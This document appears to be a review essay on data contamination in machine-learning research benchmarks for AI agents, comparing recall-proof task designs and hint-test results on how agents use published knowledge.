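# Literature use and prior knowledge in contamination-proof machine learning research tasks

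## What contamination is and what knowledge machine learning research uses

An AI research agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it work through a research problem without a person directing each step. The model proposes what to try and writes the code. The scaffold runs the code, returns the output to the model and records earlier attempts. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as this pair of model and scaffold. Many groups now test such agents on machine learning research, meaning the work of designing, training and improving models. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

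Machine learning research is unusually public. Researchers post papers, code and discussion on the open web, where developers collect text to train language models. An agent may therefore do well on a task because the solution was in its model's training data. Some designers prevent this with recall-proof tasks, on which remembering or finding a published solution cannot help. But human researchers read papers, reuse techniques from earlier projects and build on other people's code, and a task that keeps the solution out can also prevent an agent from using prior work in these ways.

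### What a research task consists of

Most tasks include a dataset, a metric that scores the result, limits on time and computing power, and a reference solution whose score is used for comparison. Many also supply starting code, a working but mediocre program for the agent to improve.

In one AIRS-Bench task, the agent writes code to train a model that judges how similar two pieces of text are. The dataset is a public collection named SICK, and the metric is Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The evaluators compare the model's predictions with the best published result. On the benchmark's scale, the weakest valid solution scores 0 and the best human solution scores 1. AIRS-Bench gives the agent no starting code. Time limits range from under an hour to more than twelve hours across the benchmarks that Lupidi and colleagues compare with their own.

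These are simplified versions of research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, acknowledges in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* that the tasks in its benchmark, RE-Bench, are smaller in scope than real research engineering and have clearer objectives and faster feedback.

The training-speed task and all its numbers are invented for illustration. The agent receives a script that trains a small language model on public web text. On one graphics processor (GPU), the script takes 40 minutes to reach a fixed loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. The agent has eight hours on the same GPU to make the script reach that loss sooner, and its score is the number of minutes the improved script takes. The reference solution is an already published script that takes 15 minutes. The setting is realistic, since one of the benchmarks in Lupidi and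 colleagues' comparison draws 76 tasks from the code repository of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### How an answer gets into a score

Contamination means that a system scored higher on a task because it saw the answer, in training or during the test, instead of working it out. Exposure alone does not count, so a model that read the solution but gained nothing from it still has a valid score, although an outsider can rarely confirm that it gained nothing.

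*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways answers reach training data: benchmark files are copied directly from public repositories, blog posts and solution write-ups keep the structure of a problem, models are later trained on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark, and developers who want a high score include benchmark data deliberately. For the training-speed task, the most likely route is ordinary web crawling. The 15-minute script is in a public repository, other people copy the repository, somebody writes a post explaining the tricks, and a developer's next crawl collects all of it. New benchmarks are hard to keep clean for the same reason. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new test sets spread quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets until developers can no longer reliably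 exclude them from training.

Contamination does not require an exact copy of a test item. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports experiments in which masked, altered or noisy versions of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field. This matters for research tasks because the answer is a method, and people often restate methods in their own words.

Competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset, are a clear example. Several benchmarks for research agents reuse them. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests an agent on such a benchmark, notes that some of the competitions have public forums and archived winning solutions that predate the training of the models involved. It concludes that its scores measure performance given the public knowledge the models already have, not the ability to solve each task from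 scratch. Comparing two agents built on the same model removes only part of the problem, because one agent may make better use of what the model remembers. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

If the agent can search the web, it can also find the answer during the test by coming across the 15-minute script. This is search-time contamination, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that it inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when they were built.

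The usual safeguard against contamination in training is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which little or nothing entered a model's training data. If the 15-minute script appeared after the cutoff, the model cannot have learned it. But cutoff dates are approximate. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover the findings of published papers, describes them that way and puts the cutoff at 1 June 2024 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. A paper from before the cutoff may never have entered the training data, and the ideas in a later paper may have circulated earlier in talks or drafts. FIRE-Bench also compares scores on papers from before and after the cutoff within each level of difficulty. It found no strong sign of contamination, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because each group had few tasks and the training data is unknown.

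### General know-how, related work and answer-specific knowledge

A model's prior knowledge is everything stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before it sees the task. Remembered answers are a small part of it. Most of the rest is what a well-read engineer would know, and it would be odd to penalize an agent for knowing it. Three kinds of knowledge need separate names.

General know-how covers techniques that apply to many tasks. One example from the training-speed task is raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) gradually at the start of training and lowering it towards the end. Thousands of projects do this, so an agent that does it is using ordinary competence.

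Related work is published research that bears on the task without solving it. Suppose a paper reports that a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, trains image classifiers in a third fewer steps, but the paper contains nothing about language models. To use it, the agent has to suspect that the gain carries over, write the optimiser into the script, find new settings for it, and check that the steps don't slow down enough to cancel the saving. It could easily fail at any of these.

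Answer-specific knowledge is the published solution to the task itself, or text that reveals it. Here that means the 15-minute script, or a forum post that lists its changes with their settings, either of which an agent could copy without doing any research.

Only answer-specific knowledge counts as contamination, whether the agent recalls it from its weights or reads it on the web. The learning-rate schedule, the optimiser paper and the fast script could each reach the agent either way. Blocking web access therefore doesn't remove an answer already in the weights, and using a task dated after the training cutoff doesn't prevent the agent from finding the answer online.

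The difference between related work and answer-specific knowledge is one of degree. The optimiser paper might have an appendix with one small language model. A blog post might test the optimiser on the same web text but aim for a different loss. A forum comment might attribute most of the fast script's gain to the optimiser without giving any settings. Each of these leaves the agent less to find out, and there is no obvious point at which the remaining work stops being research. A reasonable rough test is how many choices and experiments the agent still needs after reading the text, though two careful people could disagree about how it applies to the forum comment.

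Papers define contamination differently. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades leaks as benchmark metadata, context for the question, or the explicit answer, and counts context as a leak because it can narrow the search a great deal. The loosest grade in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) is much broader. It includes any training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark, even when no item appears in both. Applied to research tasks, that definition would make a model contaminated on one training-speed problem because it had studied another, and would cover most of what people call experience. A definition that requires the answer itself avoids this result, but it requires deciding what the answer is for each task.

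*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of agents that search the web, reports that broad knowledge from training can cover the facts a benchmark asks for even when no benchmark text has leaked, and that the usual checks for leaked text cannot detect this. In a factual quiz, knowing the fact is the whole task. In research tasks, a model that knows about a technique usually still has to make it work, so a test can reward knowledge without that knowledge being the whole answer. How much work remains varies by task. If the 15-minute script gets nearly all its speed from one well-known optimiser, then knowing which optimiser to pick is most of the answer.

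The same document can be a legitimate input to one task and contamination in another. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from researchers' real working sessions with AI agents. In one task, the agent must repair a stalled training run for a published method that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene. The agent's folder deliberately includes the paper describing the method, which serves as the specification. If the task were to invent the method, the paper would contain the answer. Two runs had the paper and both got training going again, but one met all 20 of the task's checks, while the other met only 16 because it departed from the paper's formulas in several places.

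### Where researchers use papers, techniques and code

The more researchers rely on published work, the more a test loses by excluding it, but there is little direct evidence of how much they rely on it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI, a research institute. Four of them had worked on large language models at leading companies or on prominent open-source models. Seven mentioned studying other people's work, mostly as a literature review early in a project. Owen's examples are reading papers, studying codebases and attending talks. The participants were invited or referred, and they described their work from memory, so the interviews are better evidence of which uses exist than of how much time each takes.

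Researchers use the literature partly to rule out ideas. One participant starts anything new with a short review to check that "I'm not reinventing the wheel". Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter a great deal to a project, although these seem to take little time compared with engineering. If so, a few days of reading can shape months of work, and a benchmark that fixes the problem in advance omits much of the decision about what to work on.

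Researchers also rely on papers when they implement methods. One researcher spent at least a month writing and testing variants of sparse attention taken from the literature. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another, and sparse variants reduce computation by skipping some of the comparisons. Public code shortens this kind of work, and Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023) found in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* that the share of papers with code at major machine learning conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. This trend complicates benchmark design because it makes finished answers as easy to run as related work.

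Another of Owen's participants drew a distinction that matters for testing agents. A task can be well defined because the agent's training data included relevant examples, or because the agent received documentation, as a human researcher would. The participant thought an agent that needed the examples in training would be less useful, since training data is unlikely to include examples of novel work.

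Debugging relies more on general know-how than on papers. One participant estimated that it takes about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts. Another described running the program on a single machine, comparing it with a case known to work, and then adding parts back until it breaks. This routine would work in almost any project. Much of the knowledge used in debugging is never published. The same participant said that a large part of the job, dealing with faults in big computing clusters, would not appear in a typical paper, and an agent is unlikely to have read about it either.

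Comparing a new method with earlier ones requires published results, published code and experience. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a study of recommender systems, argues that rerunning the original authors' code can reproduce their numbers without showing that the method was set up properly. It also speculates that automatic searches over settings do not replace experience with a method. A researcher without that experience may make a competitor's method look worse than it is.

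More recent evidence comes from ARE-bench, whose 75 tasks are drawn from sessions in which recruited researchers used agents on their own projects. Lin and colleagues sort the task requirements by stage, and 26 tasks include at least one from the survey stage, which covers searching the literature, judging whether an idea is new and judging whether a known method applies. Later stages also use published work, for example in adapting a method, building in open-source components and comparing methods. Lin and colleagues also note that literature review resumes after experiments in real sessions, so the early review that Owen's participants described seems to be only part of the pattern. The 26 in 75 figure cannot be used to estimate how common literature work is, because the benchmark includes only tasks of medium or high difficulty with checkable outcomes.

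Some builders of research agents have copied these habits. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), drops ideas that are too close to existing papers and queries a literature database over 20 rounds while it writes up its results. *CodeScientist* (2025) presents a system whose users must supply a hand-picked list of papers, from which it draws ideas, and a set of short code examples for common jobs, such as loading a benchmark or calling a language model. This is close to providing related work and general know-how separately, so a designer can evidently supply both on purpose.

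A test may not be able to reward general know-how and related work without also rewarding answer-specific knowledge, because an agent can get all three from the same source. On the training-speed task, an agent with open web access may find the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser paper and the 15-minute script within the same hour. An agent without the web relies on its weights, which may hold any of the three, and the evaluator usually cannot check which.

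## How tasks are made recall-proof, and which knowledge each method removes

Benchmark designers have five main ways to block recall. They can cut the agent off from the network, keep the task private, build it from a paper that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, disguise the task description, or invent a setting that no paper covers. Many benchmarks combine several of these. All five are meant to keep out answer-specific knowledge, but most also remove some related work or general know-how, in widely varying amounts.

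### Cutting off the network

*1GC-7RC* (2026) is a set of seven machine learning problems. For each one, the agent gets a training script, one GPU and 40 to 120 minutes. It may not go online, download data, code or weights, install packages or leave its working directory. It must train its models from scratch in every problem except an image-labelling task, which comes with an optional pretrained model. The organisers state these rules in the agent's instructions, then check the logs, files and record of tool calls and disqualify runs that broke a rule.

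Rules that block network access remove whatever the agent would have had to fetch. In the training-speed task, the agent loses the optimiser paper, the optimiser's public code and the 15-minute script, unless the model has already learned them. The agent keeps general knowledge, such as how learning-rate schedules work, because it doesn't need the web for that. In practice, it mostly loses recent or obscure related work and the ability to install other people's libraries, so it has to write the new optimiser from memory if it wants to use it.

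Rules can also cover what the agent submits. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. Agents may not look up solutions online, and a separate model must produce the predictions they submit, so they can't fill in test answers they remember. The evaluators also compare each agent's code with the competition's 50 top public notebooks and disqualify any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of them. Chan and colleagues concede that reused high-level strategies are hard to detect. This limits the check's usefulness for research tasks, where the strategy is often most of the answer.

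### Keeping the task private

If nobody has published the answer to a task, a model can't have learned it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the people who wrote the submissions reviewed the agents' papers. A private task doesn't strictly need any other restriction, because the agent could read anything and still lack only knowledge of the answer.

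Private tasks are hard to create and maintain. That study covers two cases, and each needed researchers who would share unpublished work and then review the results. Secrecy doesn't stop another group from publishing the same idea first, and outsiders can't look for flaws in a task they can't see. Private tasks also leak as more people use them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends gated access, user registration and agreements that prohibit redistribution. These measures depend on every user complying, and one careless upload can permanently end the protection.

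### Papers from after the cutoff

Using a recent paper is easier than finding an unpublished one. *ResearchGym* (2026) draws its tasks from award-winning papers that appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of leading models. The agent gets a starter repository, a description of the goal and constraints, and the scores of some baseline methods. It has about 24 hours on a single GPU, inside an isolated container. The metric comes from the original paper, and that paper's solution serves as a soft upper bound on the score.

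A model can't have memorised a paper published after its training cutoff, but it retains nearly everything older, including its general know-how and most of the work the paper built on. It lacks the related work published between the cutoff and the paper, which the original researchers could read but an offline agent can't. This gap may matter more than its size suggests, because new papers often respond to other recent papers.

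The paper is still on the web, so designers also have to block network access or limit search to material from before a certain date. The protection also expires, because award-winning papers attract a lot of discussion and the next generation of models will probably train on it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* therefore favours tests that designers keep rebuilding from new material. It adds that contamination is most serious for benchmarks based on reproducing or rediscovering published results, because the source papers are very likely to be in training data.

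*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder version of the same idea. It includes seven competitions from machine learning conferences and workshops held between 2022 and 2024. Top teams usually have to submit a report on their solution, but their code may not be public, so a model is less likely to have trained on it. This does little to keep the strategies out of training data, since published reports describe them. Zhang and colleagues plan to add new competitions and retire old ones once scores stop rising.

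*FIRE-Bench* shows how hard it is to tell from scores whether a cutoff has worked. It compares agents' F1 scores, which balance missed findings against false ones, on older and newer papers. On easy tasks, the o4-mini agent's score fell from 58.9 on older papers to 42.1 on newer ones, as expected if it had memorised the older ones. On hard tasks, its score rose from 15.4 to 24.8, and the GPT-5 agent's rose from 22.6 to 31.0. Memorisation can't explain a rise on papers the model has never seen. More likely, the tasks vary in difficulty more than the easy, medium and hard grades capture, and this variation makes any effect of contamination hard to detect.

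### Rewording and redacting the description

Designers can also leave the task unchanged but make it harder to recognise. In the best-known test of this method, now two years old, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand, removing every reference to Kaggle, the name of the competition and any text the agent did not strictly need. They then ran GPT-4o with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, ten times on the new versions. The agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

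Chan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it was more familiar with. They measured familiarity as the average probability the base model assigned to the tokens in a competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. They found no relationship between familiarity and performance, and concluded that contamination had minimal effect on their results, though subtler effects remained possible.

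I would put less weight on the rewording result than that conclusion suggests, for three reasons.

That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4o in 2024, but the rewording test doesn't support much beyond it. The standard errors on the two medal rates are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a real drop of two points, about a quarter of the score, would also fit the results. Only the descriptions were reworded, not the data, so an agent that opens the files may still recognise the competition. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a Titanic passenger dataset after seeing the first few. Newer, much stronger agents may also have more use for a partly remembered strategy than GPT-4o did. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports at least a bronze medal in 76.7% of runs on 30 of the competitions, though its agent had eight GPUs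 and 72 hours per task. The 2024 agent had one GPU and 24 hours, so the two medal rates aren't directly comparable.

Rewording a task removes the cue that would prompt a model to recall what it knows, but not the knowledge itself. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) applies this method to ordinary coding work outside machine learning research. It rewrites real code changes and business scenarios as colloquial requests from an invented colleague, so the agent never sees the original public wording. A model may still have trained on the original code change if that change is public.

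AIRS-Bench (Lupidi et al.) describes its 20 tasks as uncontaminated and relies on redaction, which means leaving information out. The agent gets no starting code, and the evaluators withhold the method and score of the best published paper. But the tasks use public datasets with published results from 2020 onwards, and the instructions for a task on mathematical word problems give the dataset's name (SVAMP), its columns and a sample entry. A model trained on the winning paper can recognise the task from these details. Redaction keeps the paper out of the agent's instructions but can't remove it from the model's weights, so "uncontaminated" is a stronger word than the design supports.

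The agents' solutions are somewhat reassuring about recall. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best published result came from adapting a single existing language model, RoBERTa, and reached 90.5% accuracy. The best agent reached 93.1% by adapting two models and training a small third one to combine their outputs. It evidently didn't just copy the paper, but it did use general know-how, since combining models is standard practice in prediction contests. On another task, an agent beat a 2020 result, 0.88 to 0.85, by adapting a newer model in the ordinary way. Knowing which newer model to pick probably accounted for much of the improvement.

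### Inventing a setting

None of the benchmarks above invents its setting outright. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest with DiscoGen, a program that assembles research tasks from parts. DiscoGen selects an area of machine learning, the algorithm components that the agent has to write, the datasets it may experiment on, and other datasets for the final test. In one example, the agent writes two components of a system that learns by trial and error. The agent experiments in two simulated environments, and the evaluators grade the result in two others that it is never told about. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, which reduces the risk of a leak.

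The number of possible tasks is very large. For an area with *m* replaceable components, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the underlying code, it is

N = 6 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two kinds of starting file. The next bracket counts the ways to choose at least one component. The last counts the ways to assign each dataset to experiments, the final test or neither, excluding those that leave experiments or the test without data. Language modelling has three components, four datasets and two code versions, which gives 6 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks. The total across all areas is about 99 billion, of which about 97 billion come from a single area with 17 datasets.

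Most of this variety comes from recombining familiar material. No paper may cover a particular combination, but standard methods still work on it. Goldie and colleagues tested three open models on DiscoBench, a fixed set of tasks chosen from DiscoGen, and the models produced working solutions in 52% to 66% of runs. In chess-style ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, the standard algorithms supplied with the code scored 1144 on the hidden datasets and the best model scored 998. Any of the agents could have matched the standard algorithms by writing them from memory. A low score on DiscoBench therefore partly reflects a failure to reproduce well-known methods reliably, and prior knowledge helps a good deal on the benchmark.

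Goldie and colleagues ran their tests before publication, so the models could not have seen the tasks, but the researchers accept that a fixed public set becomes exposed once it is released. They plan a private version that would combine an unfamiliar arrangement with datasets they have not mentioned publicly.

A designer could go further by replacing the clock in the training-speed task with an invented price list, on which the cost of each training step grows with the square of the batch size (the number of text samples processed at once). Engineers normally use large batches because GPUs handle them efficiently. An agent that followed this habit would run up a huge bill, and the 15-minute script, tuned for a real clock, would do badly too. General know-how would be misleading here, and an agent with none might start out ahead. Careful experimenting would still help, since a few short trial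 runs would reveal the problem.

### The case for exclusion and the case against it

The main argument for blocking recall is that it isolates reasoning and experiment. Goldie and colleagues worry that agents use solutions they have already seen to make up for poor research skills. If remembered solutions can't help, the score depends on what the agent works out during the test. There is good evidence from mathematics that recall raises scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt a standard problem set with new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 8%.

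Supporters also argue that recall-proof scores stay comparable over time. A public task gets easier with each generation of models as its solutions spread across the web, even if the models are no better at research, and a recall-proof task avoids this. But models' general know-how also improves, and only an invented setting does much to hold it constant. Chan and colleagues note that old competitions may be easier for agents that know techniques the original entrants lacked. Replacing the tasks regularly also makes scores harder to compare, because a higher score might only mean that the new tasks are easier.

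The argument against exclusion is that the test covers only part of the skill it names. In testing theory, this is a problem of content validity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that a construct is an ability that a test is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly. Construct validity is how well the test captures that ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists content validity as one kind of evidence for construct validity, and it concerns whether a test covers the full scope of the ability or only a part that is easy to measure.

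*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses two things that can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test covers only part of the ability. The full title of *1GC-7RC* is about how good AI agents are at "doing your job", but its agents can't install a library or look up other people's work, which nearly all of Owen's participants mentioned studying. The test therefore gives no credit for being excellent at finding the right paper, and doesn't penalize an agent that would spend a month reinventing a published method.

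Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, one of two models with equal engineering skill could win more medals on MLE-bench because its training data happened to include the winners' write-ups. Blocking recall is meant to remove such differences, but an invented setting can add new ones. With the invented price list, the more experienced agent could score lower because its experience is of real GPUs.

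Closing off more sources reduces irrelevant variance, but it also means the test covers less of what research involves. Which effect matters more depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Leaving out the literature does little harm if the claim is about how well an agent reasons and experiments on a fixed problem, but it is a serious omission if the claim is about research, because a researcher who wanted to beat a published result would start by reading the paper that reported it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% justify why they are a valid measure of something important, and it advises designers to discuss such trade-offs openly.

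The case for excluding answer-specific knowledge is much stronger than for excluding other knowledge. A designer can isolate reasoning and keep scores comparable without hiding the optimiser paper. The paper is lost only as a side effect of blocking the 15-minute script, and it would be worth keeping if the designer could block the script alone.

Most of these designs do not exclude prior knowledge. An agent that works offline, or on a private, recent or reworded task, still has everything in its weights. Only an invented setting excludes prior knowledge, and only to the extent that its rules depart from normal practice. Textbook algorithms beat every agent tested on DiscoBench, so it does not exclude prior knowledge.

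| Method | What the agent gets | What the method blocks | What still gets through | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network (*1GC-7RC*) | Script, data, one GPU | Web pages, downloads, new packages | Everything in the weights, including a memorised answer | Related work and public code that the model has not learned |
| Private task (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | An unpublished research question | The answer, both in training and online | General know-how, related work, similar ideas from other groups | Answer-specific knowledge only, while the task stays secret |
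| Paper from after the cutoff (*ResearchGym*) | Starter code, goal, baseline scores | Recall of the paper from the weights | Everything learned before the cutoff; the paper itself if the agent can search freely | Answer-specific knowledge and the newest related work |
| Reworded or redacted description (MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench) | The same problem and data with fewer clues | Cues that prompt recall | All three kinds, if the model recognises the task | None for certain |
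| Invented setting (DiscoBench, in part) | Rules or combinations that no paper covers | Ready-made published solutions | Careful experimenting, and standard methods where the setting resembles a real one | Answer-specific knowledge, much related work, and general know-how that the new rules contradict |

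## What agents do with relevant knowledge when they are given it

The effect of keeping the optimiser paper out of a test depends on what the agent would have done with it. An agent that would have ignored the paper or failed to implement it would score the same without it. The direct way to measure the effect is to give the agent the knowledge and see whether its score changes.

In a hint test, the same agent attempts the same task with and without a supplied piece of relevant knowledge. *ResearchGym* reports such a test on its five research tasks and explains how to interpret the results. If a description of the right idea raises the score a lot, the obstacle was choosing the idea, since the agent could evidently carry it out when given it. If the score stays about the same, the obstacle was execution, which includes writing the code, debugging it and running sound experiments.

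The second inference is weaker than the first, because a hint can also fail when the agent already knew the idea from training or when the description is too vague to act on. A short description also leaves out the settings that make a method work. An agent that fails for this reason looks like a poor engineer, although it lacked information that a human researcher would have looked up.

Hints also differ in the kind of knowledge they contain. In the first two tests below, the hints mostly describe the withheld solution, to measure what an agent can do with answer-specific knowledge. The hints in the later tests contain related work or general know-how, which is closer to what a recall-proof task takes away.

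### Speedrun records with the answer described

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger hint test. It uses the history of the NanoGPT Speedrun, the public contest that the training-speed task resembles. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under 3, in 21 successive records. In each task, the agent gets the public training script for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Zhao and colleagues dropped one record whose gain came entirely from a software upgrade, which left 19 tasks.

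Each hint describes what changed between the two records, either in pseudocode, in ordinary prose, or as a "mini-paper" that summarises the change as a publication might. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old is the training time of the script the agent starts from, t_new is the time of the next human record, and t_agent is the time of the agent's script. If the training-speed task were one of the 19, an agent that cut the script from 40 minutes to 30 would score (40 − 30) / (40 − 15) = 10/25 = 0.4. Leaving the script unchanged scores 0, matching the record scores 1, and a script that takes 45 minutes scores −0.2. The overall result is the mean across tasks, so a record that saved seconds counts as much as one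 that saved minutes.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five versions of a scaffold, which differed in how they branched between attempts and whether they set aside steps for debugging. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human contestants' speed-up on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40% to 43%, depending on the scaffold. The best result was 46%, from o3-mini with all three hints, each of which described the solution in a different form.

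The format of the hint made a large difference. o3-mini reached between 16% and 26% with prose descriptions and between 12% and 25% with mini-papers, little or no better than agents with no hint. The mini-paper is the format closest to what a researcher would read. Pseudocode, which provides part of the implementation, worked better, and this suggests that o3-mini's main difficulty was turning a described idea into working code.

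Giving the models more hints didn't reliably help either. Adding the other two hints to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in four of the five scaffolds, in one case from 40% to 24%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, but scored as high as 41% with all three. Without a hint, R1 often made no real change to the script, so it didn't make the script worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that R1 wrote buggy code when it tried to follow a complicated hint.

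Another test gave the agents documentation instead of a description of the answer. The twelfth record relies on FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast custom versions of attention, which was released in August 2024, possibly after the knowledge cutoffs of R1 and o3-mini. To check whether the models didn't know about it, Zhao and colleagues added the blog post that introduced FlexAttention, including its usage examples, to the agents' instructions. Scores on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for R1. This is only one document and one record, but it's the only part of the study that resembles looking something up, and it suggests that withholding the documentation would not have lowered these agents' scores.

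These results come from older models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test run once shows only how the models of that time performed, and reports that the best score on MLE-bench, the Kaggle benchmark, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. AI systems have also started to set records in the live speedrun. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after two other AI systems had made smaller contributions. It did so by refining low-level GPU code and avoiding repeated computation. No human had found these improvements yet, so nobody could have supplied them. Agents have clearly become better at execution since 2025, but the new records can't show how much knowledge contributed, because nobody ran the same system with some of that knowledge removed.

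### Search allowed and the method withheld

In the speedrun tests, the researchers chose what the agent read. *ResearchGym* left that to the agent. Its designers started with 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences, used GPT-5 and some simple rules to cut the list to 90, and picked five by hand. The tasks are:

- splitting materials-science text into units that a model can process
- matching images with captions when the queries differ from the training data
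- explaining which parts of a time series led to a prediction
- learning new image classes without forgetting old ones
- generating synthetic experience for a system that learns by trial and error

The designers removed each paper's method from the starter repository, then temporarily put it back to confirm that the setup could reproduce the published scores.

The agent could use a database of academic papers, a library of public models, Kaggle datasets and a web search engine. The designers limited web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the five papers. The agent could therefore consult several years of related work, but nothing from the last months before the papers came out.

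The main agent used GPT-5 and had three runs per task, each with 12 hours and $10 of model use. On average, it completed 26.5% of the five tasks' 39 sub-tasks. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline already in the repository. That run, on time-series explanation, also beat the paper's withheld method by about 7% when the benchmark averaged two versions of the main metric. On one version it scored 0.589, against 0.463 for the withheld method and 0.448 for the baseline. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the withheld method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573).

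The agents rarely searched the literature, although their instructions strongly encouraged it. They settled early on one approach, often one suggested by the baseline code, and then made small changes to it. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier classes. On the materials task, the agents wrote text-matching rules every time, whereas the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained on them.

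These low scores are therefore very weak evidence of how much the literature helps. An agent that doesn't search would probably have scored about the same without network access. A benchmark that offers a search tool needs to record whether agents use it before anyone can treat its scores as a measure of knowledge use.

### Was execution the larger obstacle?

The designers then ran the hint test, giving the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea without code or settings. Scores stayed below the baselines, and they concluded that execution was a bigger obstacle than finding ideas.

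The synthetic-experience task supports this strongly. The hint described a model that generates new training examples and favours the most useful ones. The agent's plan restated the method correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and the store for synthetic data was empty at every checkpoint. The agent kept predicting that results would improve. Its final return was 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method and 1,407 for the best run without a hint. The hinted method was harder to build than the agent's own ideas, and the agent did worse for following it, much as R1 did in the speedrun tests.

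The results on the other tasks are less clear. The table gives each score as a fraction of the paper's result, so 1 means the agent matched the paper.

| Task | Average of three runs without hint | Best of three runs without hint | Run with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes | 0.403 | 0.943 | 0.885 |
| Materials-science text | 0.165 | 0.494 | 0.829 |
| Matching images and captions | 0.626 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
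| Explaining time series | 0.635 | 1.072 | No valid result |
| Synthetic experience | 0.141 | 0.343 | 0.021 |

The designers compare the hinted runs with the best unhinted runs. The hinted run scored well above the best unhinted run on the materials task but did not beat it on the other four, which fits their conclusion on those four. But the best of three attempts is a demanding standard for a single hinted run. Compared with the average unhinted run, the hint improved the score on three tasks and more than doubled it on two of them. Neither comparison is conclusive. On learning new classes, the standard deviation of the unhinted runs was 0.39, nearly as large as their average, so a single hinted run could easily have scored high or low by luck.

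Even the gain on the materials task may not reflect a better idea. The score combines results on two datasets. The best unhinted run scored 41.85, almost half of the baseline's 84.4, which is what a run would get if it roughly matched the baseline on one dataset and never finished the other. The hinted run finished both but scored below the baseline on each. Hinted runs also completed 56.2% of sub-tasks overall, about twice the share for unhinted runs, plausibly because an agent given an idea spends less time looking for one and has more time to run experiments. If so, a hint can raise a score even when the choice of idea wasn't what held the agent back.

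When the designers gave the best unhinted run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve, so a shortage of time was probably not the main problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 0.621 with GPT-5.2-Codex and no hint, while the hinted GPT-5 agent averaged 0.533. Codex had a larger budget, so the comparison is loose, but a newer model in a different scaffold did at least as well without the idea as the older one did with it. Execution was clearly an obstacle on all five tasks, but five hinted runs are too few to establish whether it was a larger obstacle than not having the idea.

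### Supplying papers, code and standard recipes

The evidence that related work helps is stronger when someone has already found it and turned it into working code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests this on five papers from PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published papers from scratch. It uses a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades the agent's code without running it. The agent always has the target paper, so the test concerns background knowledge.

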